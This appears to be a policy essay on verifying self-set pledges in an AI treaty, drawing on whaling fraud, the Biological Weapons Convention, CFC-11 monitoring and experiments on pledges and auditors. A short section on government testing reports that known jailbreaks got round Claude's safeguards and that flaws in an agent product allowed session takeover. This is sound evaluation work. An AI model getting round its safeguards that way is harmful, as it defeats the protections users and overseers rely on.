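| Whales | Reported | Killed |
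|---|---|---|
| Antarctic humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Antarctic sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| North Pacific right | 11 | 681 |
| Antarctic fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The fleets reported more fin whales than they killed. Ivashchenko and Clapham aren't sure why, but the fleets may have needed to report enough legal catches to account for their products.

The false figures also led the IWC to make a harmful decision. Soviet reports listed many undersized female sperm whales as males. The commission concluded that whalers were killing too many males in the North Pacific, and it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres so that fleets would take more of the smaller females. But the females were already severely depleted.

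Whaling is an imperfect guide to self-set pledges because whaling states shared the same catch limits and bans on hunting certain species. A state that writes its own pledge can promise less, which leaves it less to lie about. The 1961–62 Antarctic season is a closer match, because the Soviet Union voluntarily set its own quota at 20 percent of the total catch limit. It reported taking 18.5 percent of the whales killed that season but actually took 28 percent.

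The pressure to cheat came from the planning system. The State Planning Committee set production targets regardless of how many whales were left. Crews that met or exceeded their targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salary, and the next year's target often rose to the level they had just reached. The industry did not need to make a profit, so falling whale numbers did not restrain it as early as they might have restrained a private firm.

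Soviet inspectors aboard the ships knew about the illegal catches. In 1966 inspectors on one fleet, the Dalniy Vostok, wrote that 4,391 of its 6,006 whales had been caught in violation of the rules, and that the fleet had still missed its target. Two years later inspectors on the same fleet received two telegrams at once. In one, a vice-minister objected to further illegal catches. In the other, different officials suggested adding 12,000 tonnes to the production target. The ministry then told inspectors and fleet managers to make sure the fleet met its plan.

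The government therefore had accurate records and honest internal reports but sent false reports abroad, so training its officials to report better would not have helped. A ministry that runs its own AI programme could come under similar pressure if it promotes staff for deploying systems on time and also reports on whether they ran the safety tests.

State ownership was not necessary for false reporting, because Japan's commercial fleets appear to have done it too. *What's the Catch?* compared Japan's reported catch of sperm whales in the North Pacific with the true Soviet catch, which included 12,578 females, only 824 of them of legal size. Adjusted for hunting effort, Japan reported up to 9.1 times as many legal-sized females, probably because its whalers overstated the lengths of small ones. In the United States, publicly owned utilities broke pollution rules only somewhat more often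 than private ones. In whaling, state ownership seems to have mattered mostly because it put the planner, the whaler and the inspector under one authority.

### Observers on the ships

The International Whaling Commission began placing international observers on whaling ships in 1972. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, large-scale illegal Soviet whaling then stopped, although some fleets falsified data for a few more years. The suspiciously high share of large females in Japan's reports also fell markedly.

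Whales had become scarce by 1972, and two Soviet factory fleets had already stopped whaling, so catches would have fallen somewhat anyway. Scarcity explains the change in the Japanese figures less well, because another country's reports changed in the same way when cheating became harder.

The scheme was obviously flawed because Soviet and Japanese observers sometimes watched each other's fleets, and both countries had something to hide and could gain by being lenient. Auditors may be lenient for a similar reason when the factory they inspect pays them, a problem that researchers later tested by experiment. In the summer of 1972, Soviet whalers killed 17 blue whales off the American west coast and did not report them.

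The observers also arrived very late, after the Soviet Union had opposed the scheme for years. According to *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972*, whale populations had suffered severe damage by then. Many IWC members knew that the Soviet fleets were breaking the rules but probably didn't know the scale. The full figures came out only after the Cold War, partly thanks to Soviet biologists who had preserved the real data.

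An AI treaty could face the same delay. The government with the most to hide has the most reason to delay inspections, and it can do so if the treaty requires consensus to approve inspectors.

### Biological weapons declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. It has 189 parties but no inspectors. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it also has no international organisation to implement it, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). In 2022 the parties agreed to expand the support unit from three people to four.

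In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year, in declarations called confidence-building measures. Each government is due to report by 15 April on its research centres, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws and any past weapons work. The convention's text doesn't require these declarations, and Shearer, Potter and colleagues explain in *BWC confidence-building measures* that they are not legally binding.

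Participation has grown slowly. According to Shearer and colleagues, no more than half of the parties filed in any year before 2021. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, a record at the time. By 12 September 2025, five months after that year's deadline, 108 parties, or 57 percent, had filed. Nearly forty years after the parties agreed to file, around two in five still don't in a typical year. By comparison, 88 percent of the governments legally required to file a first transparency report under the Paris Agreement did so within about 18 months, but those reports also came with more money and diplomatic attention.

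Even when a state submits a declaration, it may not reveal much. CBW Events reports broad agreement that the forms contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying. More demanding questions might produce more useful answers, but states might also give fewer of them. Some governments also keep their declarations from the public.

The Soviet Union's declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention left out a large, secret weapons programme. The country had helped create the convention, but expanded the programme at about the time the convention took effect. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. When the Soviet Union took part in the first exchange of declarations in 1987, the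 programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Defectors revealed far more than the forms did. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia declared a past offensive programme. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access disputes. The US State Department has since assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

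Declarations may still help governments that intend to comply. Compiling one makes ministries that seldom talk to each other list what they are doing, and CBW Events suggests that this can reveal activities the government had overlooked. The factories that reduced pollution after writing plans seem to have benefited similarly. Declarations don't help in this way when a government already knows about a programme and wants to hide it.

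The convention lets a state complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which both countries denied. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Even if more members had supported it, the United States or any of the other four permanent members could have vetoed it. Such a procedure gives little protection against a permanent member, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both permanent members.

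### Twenty-five years without verification

Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a binding protocol with inspections, but the talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A review conference in 2022 set up a working group to try again. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed on about 90 percent of a draft report but had not settled several of the hardest issues. The group had one more week of talks scheduled for December, before a review conference in 2027. Even a finished report would mainly recommend further steps and could not by itself authorize inspections.

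The group works by consensus, so one government can hold up the rest. The same rule has disrupted the convention's annual meetings. Russia objected to how observers might take part, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) describes the meetings since 2022 as minimal procedural affairs. In December 2025, delegations from 119 parties came to Geneva for a planned three-day meeting. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that they couldn't agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and closed the meeting on the first day.

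Pledge and review depends on meetings at which governments examine each other's reports. If a treaty requires unanimity to hold such a meeting, a government that doesn't want to be questioned can block it without breaking any rule.

CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping these weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. Even without inspections, a clear ban can discourage governments that had little interest in the weapons. A treaty of self-set pledges with no common prohibition would offer less of that benefit.

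### A banned gas that outsiders could measure

A violation of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, ended much sooner. The treaty required developing countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Governments report their own production, and the reported world total had been close to zero since 2006. Existing foam and old equipment still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have declined.

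In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, after 2012. They had measured CFC-11 in the air at sites far from any factory and found that its concentration was falling more slowly than before. The simplest explanation was new, unreported production.

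A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with models of how wind carries gas, to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the yearly increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world, so the remainder was harder to locate. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

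China inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. Global emissions fell from an average of about 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, roughly their level before the violation. Outsiders were able to detect the problem and confirm that it had stopped without sending inspectors into China.

Apart from measurement, the Chinese case differed from Soviet whaling in who seems to have broken the rules. Private factories appear to have made and used the gas illegally, so the Chinese government could act against them without admitting to cheating of its own. The government had also received money from the treaty's fund to close its CFC plants, so it could expect awkward questions about what the money had achieved. If a state programme had been the source, the measurements would have been just as good, but the government might have denied them for longer.

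Outsiders have few ways of checking AI pledges that are comparable to taking an air sample. They can estimate the size of a data centre but cannot detect a skipped test, so a pledge about how much computing power a government will use would be closer to the CFC-11 case than a pledge about testing would be.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government rejected contract terms in which Anthropic limited the government's use of its AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Defense Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's account, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

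On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the bans, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to MeriTalk, the label also stops contractors from using the company's models on defence contracts.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeal brief that a federal court in California had provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March. The same court ruled against the government again in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

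The appeals court in Washington, which handled the other designation, was much more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. On 25 September, after the 180 days had run out, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk.

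On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when the legal writer Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

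The government has a serious argument that Congress and the courts should decide what is lawful, because elected officials, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters for how the army fights. On this view, a company that can change how its model behaves during a war is a real risk to the people relying on it. The Pentagon has also had its own directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, so it can reject a supplier's limits without rejecting all limits.

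But a government that writes its own limits can also revise them. If the United States submitted "any lawful use" as a pledge under an AI treaty, it would be promising other countries only to obey the law, much of which it writes and interprets itself. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the government would refuse to make pledges, and better evidence that it would keep the military parts of those pledges permissive.

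It also shows a limit on the companies' own record. A developer can promise to restrict dangerous uses of its models, but one of its most powerful customers may punish it for keeping the promise. SB 53 cannot protect a company from federal procurement decisions, so some of the good behaviour the law encourages may depend on national governments not objecting.

### AI that governments own or run

No government has publicly demonstrated a model of its own that matches the best ones from private companies, though several have built weaker ones. A research institute owned by Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023, and state-owned China Telecom announced in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips.

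State-owned models can be open. In 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released the AI model Apertus, along with its training methods and details of its data. Outsiders can examine it far more closely than any leading commercial model. But Apertus was built for research and public use, unlike a military model.

Companies supply most of the strongest AI systems that governments run. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. That June, Anthropic introduced versions of Claude for classified work, which it had trained to refuse less often when handling classified material. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

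These arrangements leave a gap between company rules and state pledges. A company's framework may describe how it tested the original model, but the government decides which tools to connect to the model, what to use it for and who may know about it. An outsider could read every public document about the model without learning whether it helps choose targets.

Since 2020, American civilian agencies have had to publish lists of how they use AI, which offers a small test of how well a government reports on its own AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked these lists in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of their lists were comprehensive, and the other fifteen had missing or inaccurate data.

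Carelessness and unclear instructions explain these errors better than deceit, since the agencies had little to hide. The errors still matter for a treaty, because a government can't report accurately to others on uses it hasn't counted. An auditor found them because it could compare the lists with the rules and question the agencies, much as Illinois's company audits are supposed to work. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to publish such lists.

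### Government testing before release

The US government has also tested AI models with the companies' permission. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not let the institute block a release. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on national security and competitiveness.

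The institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 the next month. The tests covered biological and cyber abilities, among others. The agencies also tried publicly known ways of getting round Claude's safeguards, and most worked on the version they tested. They noted that their time and resources were limited, so finding no dangerous result did not prove a model safe.

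Testing can also lead directly to repairs. In 2025 the American centre found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Combined with another attack, the flaws could have let someone take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of receiving the report.

This is encouraging evidence about voluntary access, but the companies had good reasons to welcome testers. They got free expert help, built good relations with a regulator and potential customer, and learned about flaws before criminals did. A government that opened a military model to foreign testers would show its rivals the weaknesses of a weapon.

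Under the American arrangement, a government agency tests models that companies want to sell, but nobody from another country tests the versions the US government uses. The agency is part of the same government that buys models and has excluded Anthropic's. Its findings may be sound, but a rival state would have little reason to accept them as an independent check.

Two allied agencies tested the same model together and published the results. Countries could try this first with commercial models, where less is secret. That would give their experts practice at agreeing on methods, but it would not show whether their governments would ever open their own systems to testing.

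### What selected cases can prove

The Soviet cases show that a government can lie in a treaty report about a programme it owns. Production targets led to false reports in whaling, and military secrecy did so in biology. Neither case shows how often this happens. People know about them because biologists kept records, officials defected and the Soviet state collapsed. A concealed programme that never had a defector would not appear in the history books, and neither would most governments that reported honestly.

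Suppose someone counts two parties to the Biological Weapons Convention that ran secret weapons programmes, the Soviet Union and, on a much smaller scale, South Africa in the 1980s. The true total is probably about two if nine in ten such programmes eventually come to light, but about eight if only one in four does. We can't tell from the known cases which total is closer to the truth.

The same caution applies to the success with CFC-11, because scientists already had decades of measurements of the gas and two of their stations happened to be downwind of the factories.

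A change within one case is more informative than a count of cases. The same countries hunted whales under the same convention before and after 1972, but their reports became more accurate once foreign observers were on board. Whales also became scarcer, which complicates the comparison, but it still suggests that outside access can improve a state's reports without changing who owns the programme.

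## Experiments on pledges, penalties and auditors, and surveys of experts

In a laboratory, or among a few hundred factories, researchers can apply a rule to some participants at random and compare them with the rest. They can't go back and test observers on whaling fleets this way by assigning them to half of the fleets in 1972. But the participants in the experiments were students and factory owners, so applying the results to governments requires a larger inference than applying the whaling records does.

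### The public-goods game

Most experiments on pledges use some form of the public-goods game, in which each player stands for a country and chooses how much to give to something that benefits everyone. Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, used a simple version for two players. Each starts with 12 tokens, keeps whatever they don't contribute, and earns 0.75 for every token that either player contributes. A player who contributes x while the other contributes y therefore earns

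12 − x + 0.75(x + y).

| | Second player gives 12 | Second player gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First player gives 12 | Both earn 18 | First earns 9, second earns 21 |
| First player gives 0 | First earns 21, second earns 9 | Both earn 12 |

A player who contributes a token worth 1 gets back only 0.75, although the two players together receive 1.5. Whatever the other player does, a player earns 3 more by contributing nothing than by contributing everything. If both players therefore contribute nothing, each ends up with 12 instead of the 18 each would have had if both had contributed everything.

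Delaying an AI system for three months of safety tests has a similar structure. The country that waits bears all the losses from the delay, while its rivals share the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe.

Real players usually give something anyway, because many people will cooperate as long as others do. Their contributions tend to shrink over repeated rounds as they meet partners who give less. Pledge and review, in which players first promise a contribution and hear what others think of it, would help if it stopped this decline.

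### Reviews that changed promises more than payments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this with 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, divided into 39 groups of five. Each student had five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every player in the group €0.05. The group also faced a catastrophe that would cost each player €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and each chip above 50 reduced its probability by 2 percentage points.

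Above that threshold, giving a red chip cost a player €1 and saved them an expected €0.40, plus the €0.05 payment. The five players together gained €2.25 from each red chip given. The group therefore did best if everyone gave everything, but each player did better by keeping the red chips.

The students first proposed targets for the group, and the median became the target. Each student then made a non-binding pledge to contribute a certain amount. They contributed in two stages and saw the first-stage contributions before the second. After three practice rounds, they played once for money.

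In some groups, the students also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Students who knew there would be a review after the pledges or at the end proposed targets about 13 chips higher out of 100. Higher targets went with higher pledges. Contributions changed less. The two earlier reviews had no detectable effect on them, while groups with a final review gave 19 percent more than groups with no review (roughly 69 chips instead of 58). That increase would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent, a large benefit if it is real. But there were only ten groups in each of these two versions, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 11 percent of the time. The evidence that review raises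 promises is stronger than the evidence that it raises contributions, though the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on contributions.

In every version, the average contribution was below the average pledge. Students who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes hardly anything, so high pledges needed checking more than low ones did.

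The grades gave students a reason to pledge cautiously. In the final review, a student who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had pledged less and contributed the same amount. Students also graded themselves more leniently than others did, with an average of 2.4 from themselves and 3.6 from the others (lower is better).

One or two uncooperative players could lower a whole group's contributions. Barrett and Dannenberg defined a free rider as someone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. Only one of the eleven groups that contributed at least 75 chips had a free rider, while the six groups that made catastrophe certain had 1.7 on average. Other players who saw the low contributions cut their own in the second stage. One or two uncooperative states could similarly weaken an AI treaty among a few leading powers.

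### What the power to reject a pledge adds

In Lippert and Tremewan's two-player game, students in Auckland did much better with pledges. About 310 students played 20 rounds each, with a new random partner every round. Some contributed without pledging. The others pledged first, saw each other's pledges and then voted on them. If both voted yes, the computer carried out both pledges. Otherwise, neither contributed and each received a fallback payment.

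The experimenters varied the fallback payment. In one version it was always 12. In the other two it was 6 or 18 at random, and the players learned the amounts before pledging in one and only between the pledge and the vote in the other. Earnings were about 10 percent higher in all three versions than in the game without pledges, which more than doubled the gain from cooperation. With the fixed fallback, average contributions rose from 2.6 tokens to 5.5 and did not decline over the 20 rounds.

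The payoff table shows why the vote helped. Suppose one player pledges 12 and the other pledges nothing. Without a vote, the first would earn 9 and the second 21. With a vote and a fallback payoff of 12 each, the first player rejects the deal and both earn 12, so the second gains nothing by holding back. If the second player pledges 6 instead, the first loses only 1.5 by rejecting the deal, while the second loses 7.5. A cooperative player can therefore safely make a generous offer and can punish a stingy one at little loss. Given how people voted with the fixed fallback, pledging nothing was the worst choice.

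In Magdeburg, by contrast, generous players took all the risk, and reviewers could do no more than give bad grades. The Auckland game had perfect enforcement as well as a right of rejection, because neither player could break the pledges once both had approved them. It also had two players instead of five and many more rounds, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the approval vote.

Lippert and Tremewan compare the vote to a government's choice of whether to join a treaty after seeing what the others offer. The comparison fits 2015 reasonably well, when governments announced intended pledges before the Paris Agreement existed, but it fits the later rounds poorly because each new pledge stands whether or not the other governments approve. The leading AI powers could agree that each round of pledges takes effect only when all of them accept it. That would be much easier for three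 governments than for 194, but it would not make anyone carry out an approved pledge.

Over 80 percent of pairs reached agreement when both players had a fallback of 6, but only about 10 percent did when both had 18. When the fallbacks differed and both players knew it in advance, those with the higher fallback reduced their pledges over the rounds, apparently because they learned that their partners would accept almost anything. A government that thinks it is winning a race to build better AI has a high fallback, so it could refuse an agreement or offer very little.

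The theory behind this experiment, from the economist Bård Harstad, predicted that pledges would help only if players were uncertain about the fallbacks, but contributions were highest without uncertainty. Players who drew a high fallback after pledging often approved, apparently out of kindness, a deal that cost them money, which gave their partners less reason to pledge a lot. Predictions about treaties from the same kind of theory also deserve some caution.

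### Penalties that players could avoid

A later experiment is closer to the idea of adding an enforcer to commitments that each party writes for itself. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, recruited 371 people through the National University of Singapore and put them in groups of three. In each round, a player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 points for each unit. But production also created a risk of disaster for everyone:

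risk = (total production ÷ 100)².

A disaster wiped out a player's earnings for that round. Purely selfish players would each produce 25.8 units, face a 60 percent risk of disaster and earn about 124 points on average. If each produced 19.2 units, the risk would be 33 percent and they would earn about 154.

After three ordinary rounds, most groups received new rules for the remaining 15. In the versions with pledges, players promised a maximum production level for three rounds at a time, and the group accepted or rejected the pledges by majority vote. Each player could then join the agreement or stay out. In some versions, members lost 8 points for every unit they produced above their pledge. In some, players could award each other reputation points, and an environmental organisation planted a tree in the name of whoever finished with the most reputation points.

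| Version | Average production | Average pledge | Joined | Members pledging less than they had produced before | Members keeping their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | | | | |
| Peer evaluation only | 23.2 | | | | |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 25.4 | 85% | 33% | 91% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 25.7 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 26.3 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
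| All three | 23.6 | 26.0 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

Most players joined and over 90 percent of members kept their promises, yet production was practically the same in all six versions. The average pledge permitted more production than players chose. Compliance rates alone would therefore make these agreements look successful, as they would for national climate pledges that require little beyond existing policy.

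Del Ponte and colleagues set the penalty high enough that, if everyone joined and pledged 19.2 units or less, selfish players would produce the amount that was best for the group. But players controlled when the penalty applied by choosing their own pledge. Someone who pledged 19 units and produced 24 would lose 40 points, while someone who pledged 26 and produced 24 would lose nothing, however large the penalty was.

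Penalties improved compliance and tied production more closely to players' pledges. They may also have discouraged people from joining, since participation fell from 89 to 67 percent when penalties were added to peer evaluation. That drop could be due to chance, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Peer evaluation failed for a different reason. Players gave fewer points to heavy producers, but the heavy producers didn't produce less as a result. In the version without penalties, people with undemanding pledges even received more points. Peer evaluation may also have made pledges less ambitious in that version, but this result isn't statistically significant after the same correction.

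This logic is the same whether the player stands for a state or a company. An AI developer under SB 53 can also make a penalty irrelevant by writing a framework that it would follow anyway. Unlike a state, which can also avoid the penalty by staying out of the treaty, the developer can't opt out. An enforcer would make self-set promises more reliable but not stronger, and in a treaty it might also deter some states from joining.

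### Standards that players did not write

Penalties have worked better where the players did not choose what counted as a violation. Del Ponte and colleagues cite experiments by Tyran and Feld (2006) and by Cherry and McEvoy (2013) in which players could adopt a system that punished anyone who failed to contribute fully. Contributions rose when the penalty was high enough to deter selfish players and, in Cherry and McEvoy's game, when the agreement required everyone to join. Cherry and McEvoy took the penalties from deposits players had already paid, which would also be one way to fine a powerful state.

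A common standard can work without demanding the maximum. *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviews several of these studies. In an experiment by Dannenberg (2016), agreements that required a modest minimum from everyone did better than those that required full contributions, unless players could punish each other. The demanding agreements tended to collapse after a few early violations. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) found that players cooperated more when they negotiated one commitment that applied equally to everyone than when each chose their own.

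These results support a short list of common minimum duties in an AI treaty, with self-set pledges above them. With a minimum such as "test every frontier model for biological-weapons risks before anyone deploys it", an enforcer would at least have a standard that no government could lower on its own.

A rule against lowering pledges is a less certain remedy. The OECD review describes an experiment by Gallier and Sturm (2021) in which players had to contribute at least as much in each round as in the one before. Players held back at the start to avoid locking themselves in, which may have reduced the total gain. An older study by Dorsey (1992) found that allowing only upward revisions raised contributions, especially when the group had a clear target. The Paris ratchet may have given some governments a similar reason to start low.

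All these games greatly simplify relations between states. The Singapore players were anonymous, so a bad reputation lasted only until the game ended. Governments deal with each other for decades, which could make peer review more effective than it was in the laboratory. The players also earned only about 11 Singapore dollars on average for half an hour, while governments may gain far more from breaking a promise. And a state isn't a single player, since the ministry that signs a pledge may not control the one that has to carry it out. The OECD calls laboratory findings illustrative rather than predictive, which is about right, because they are better at exposing a loophole in a set of rules than at forecasting how often governments would use it.

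### Auditors in Gujarat

Players in the games had accurate information about what others had done. A treaty partner would often have to rely on an inspector who has their own incentives.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied those incentives in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state certified the auditors, limited how many factories a team could audit, made factories change auditors after three years, and could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

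These safeguards failed. When another team rechecked factories in the ordinary system, 59 percent of its readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, compared with only 7 percent of the auditors' readings. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Many audits also cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors probably invented their numbers.

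The researchers and the state's pollution regulator then tried a different arrangement. From 473 factories, they chose about half at random and made four changes for them:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. At 45,000 rupees (roughly $900), it was almost twice what other factories reported paying.
- A separate team made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings.
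- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of all readings as within the limits. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors.

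Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was mostly in water pollution and was largest among the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Some of the average effect came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings roughly halves it.

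We can't tell which of the four changes mattered most, because the same factories got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes probably also depended on each other. For example, random assignment would achieve little if auditors expected no recheck, because a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor.

Honest auditing in Gujarat was backed by a regulator that could order a factory's water and electricity cut off, and that had disconnected about one in ten of these factories in the year before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues expected factories to reduce pollution only if an honest report of high pollution would cost them more than reducing it. An honest audit of a state with no such authority above it might produce a more accurate report without changing the state's behavior. The experiment also covered mostly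 textile factories under one regulator, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

### Who would audit a state

Under Illinois law, large AI developers will hire their own auditors, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The law has safeguards, but Gujarat's certification rules and penalties also seemed reasonable as written. Auditors may have a stronger incentive to please their clients in AI, since only a handful of companies need such an audit and losing one client would seriously hurt a specialist firm. Illinois could instead assign auditors itself, pay them from a fee on all large developers and have a second team repeat some of the work.

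An international secretariat is the obvious body to assign auditors for a treaty. The UN climate secretariat already picks review teams from experts nominated by governments and doesn't let them review their own countries. Choosing teams at random would also make it harder for two governments with something to hide to inspect each other, as governments did with whaling observers.

The auditors' funding is harder to keep independent. The United States and China are together responsible for paying more than two-fifths of the UN's regular budget, and the United States has often paid late. If these two leading AI powers also paid for most of the AI inspections, either could weaken the inspections by withholding its share. Governments could pay several years in advance, but they would have to agree to do so before knowing what the auditors would find.

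The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is the closest thing to a centrally paid auditor of states. It pays its own inspectors from its members' contributions. But a government can refuse particular inspectors, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their sites to offer for inspection. These five would probably want at least as much control over access to their military AI.

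Rechecking an AI test would also be more intrusive than rechecking was in Gujarat, where the second team could sample the same chimney a week or two later. Inspectors would need the same version of the model, so the government would have to store a copy and give a second group of foreigners access to it. Commercial models would again be easier to start with. An internationally assigned auditor for the companies that make them would be much closer to the Gujarat experiment than an auditor for an army.

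### What experts think makes a pledge credible

For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) surveyed 829 climate negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries. According to the OECD's summary, they asked each expert how ambitious their own country's pledge was given its economic capacity, and how likely that country and others were to keep their pledges.

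The experts rated the boldest pledges as the most credible, especially in Europe. This goes against the common assumption that governments must choose between bold and credible pledges, and it differs from the Magdeburg game, where a high pledge could mean very little. The quality of a country's institutions, rather than its wealth, best predicted how credible the experts found its pledge.

Good institutions could plausibly explain both ratings. A government with competent ministries may promise more because it knows what it can deliver, and independent courts may make it keep its promises, as they did in the Netherlands. If so, pressing a government with weak institutions to promise more would not make its pledge more credible. The experts may also have rated certain countries highly on both questions simply because they thought well of them. Their answers did not closely match Climate Action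 Tracker's ratings or the number of climate laws a country had. They may have known things that those measures miss, or been wrong.

In its own survey for the Paris Agreement's tenth anniversary, the OECD collected 70 responses from officials in 64 countries and 178 from outside experts, mostly academics. It asked them to compare the world as it is with one in which the agreement had never existed. The OECD converted their answers, which ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged them.

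| Statement about 2024 | With the Paris Agreement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials: cutting emissions is a priority in my country | 84 | 51 |
| Officials: my country's policies are stringent | 70 | 41 |
| Outside experts: cutting emissions is an international priority | 65 | 45 |
| Outside experts: policies worldwide are stringent | 52 | 32 |

Both groups thought the agreement had made a considerable difference. But the outside experts' score for international priority had hardly changed since 2015, when it was 63, so on that question they were crediting the agreement with preventing a decline that nobody can observe. Each respondent also had to imagine what would have replaced the agreement, and two people who gave the same score may have imagined very different alternatives.

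Many respondents had reason to think well of the treaty. Most official responses came from institutions, so governments were partly assessing their own work. On average, officials "somewhat agreed" that progress at home matched their national pledges. Outside experts gave scores of only 25 to 37 for whether policies internationally were on track or consistent with each other. The scores aren't directly comparable because officials rated their own countries and the experts rated policies internationally, but the students in Magdeburg also graded themselves more generously than others did.

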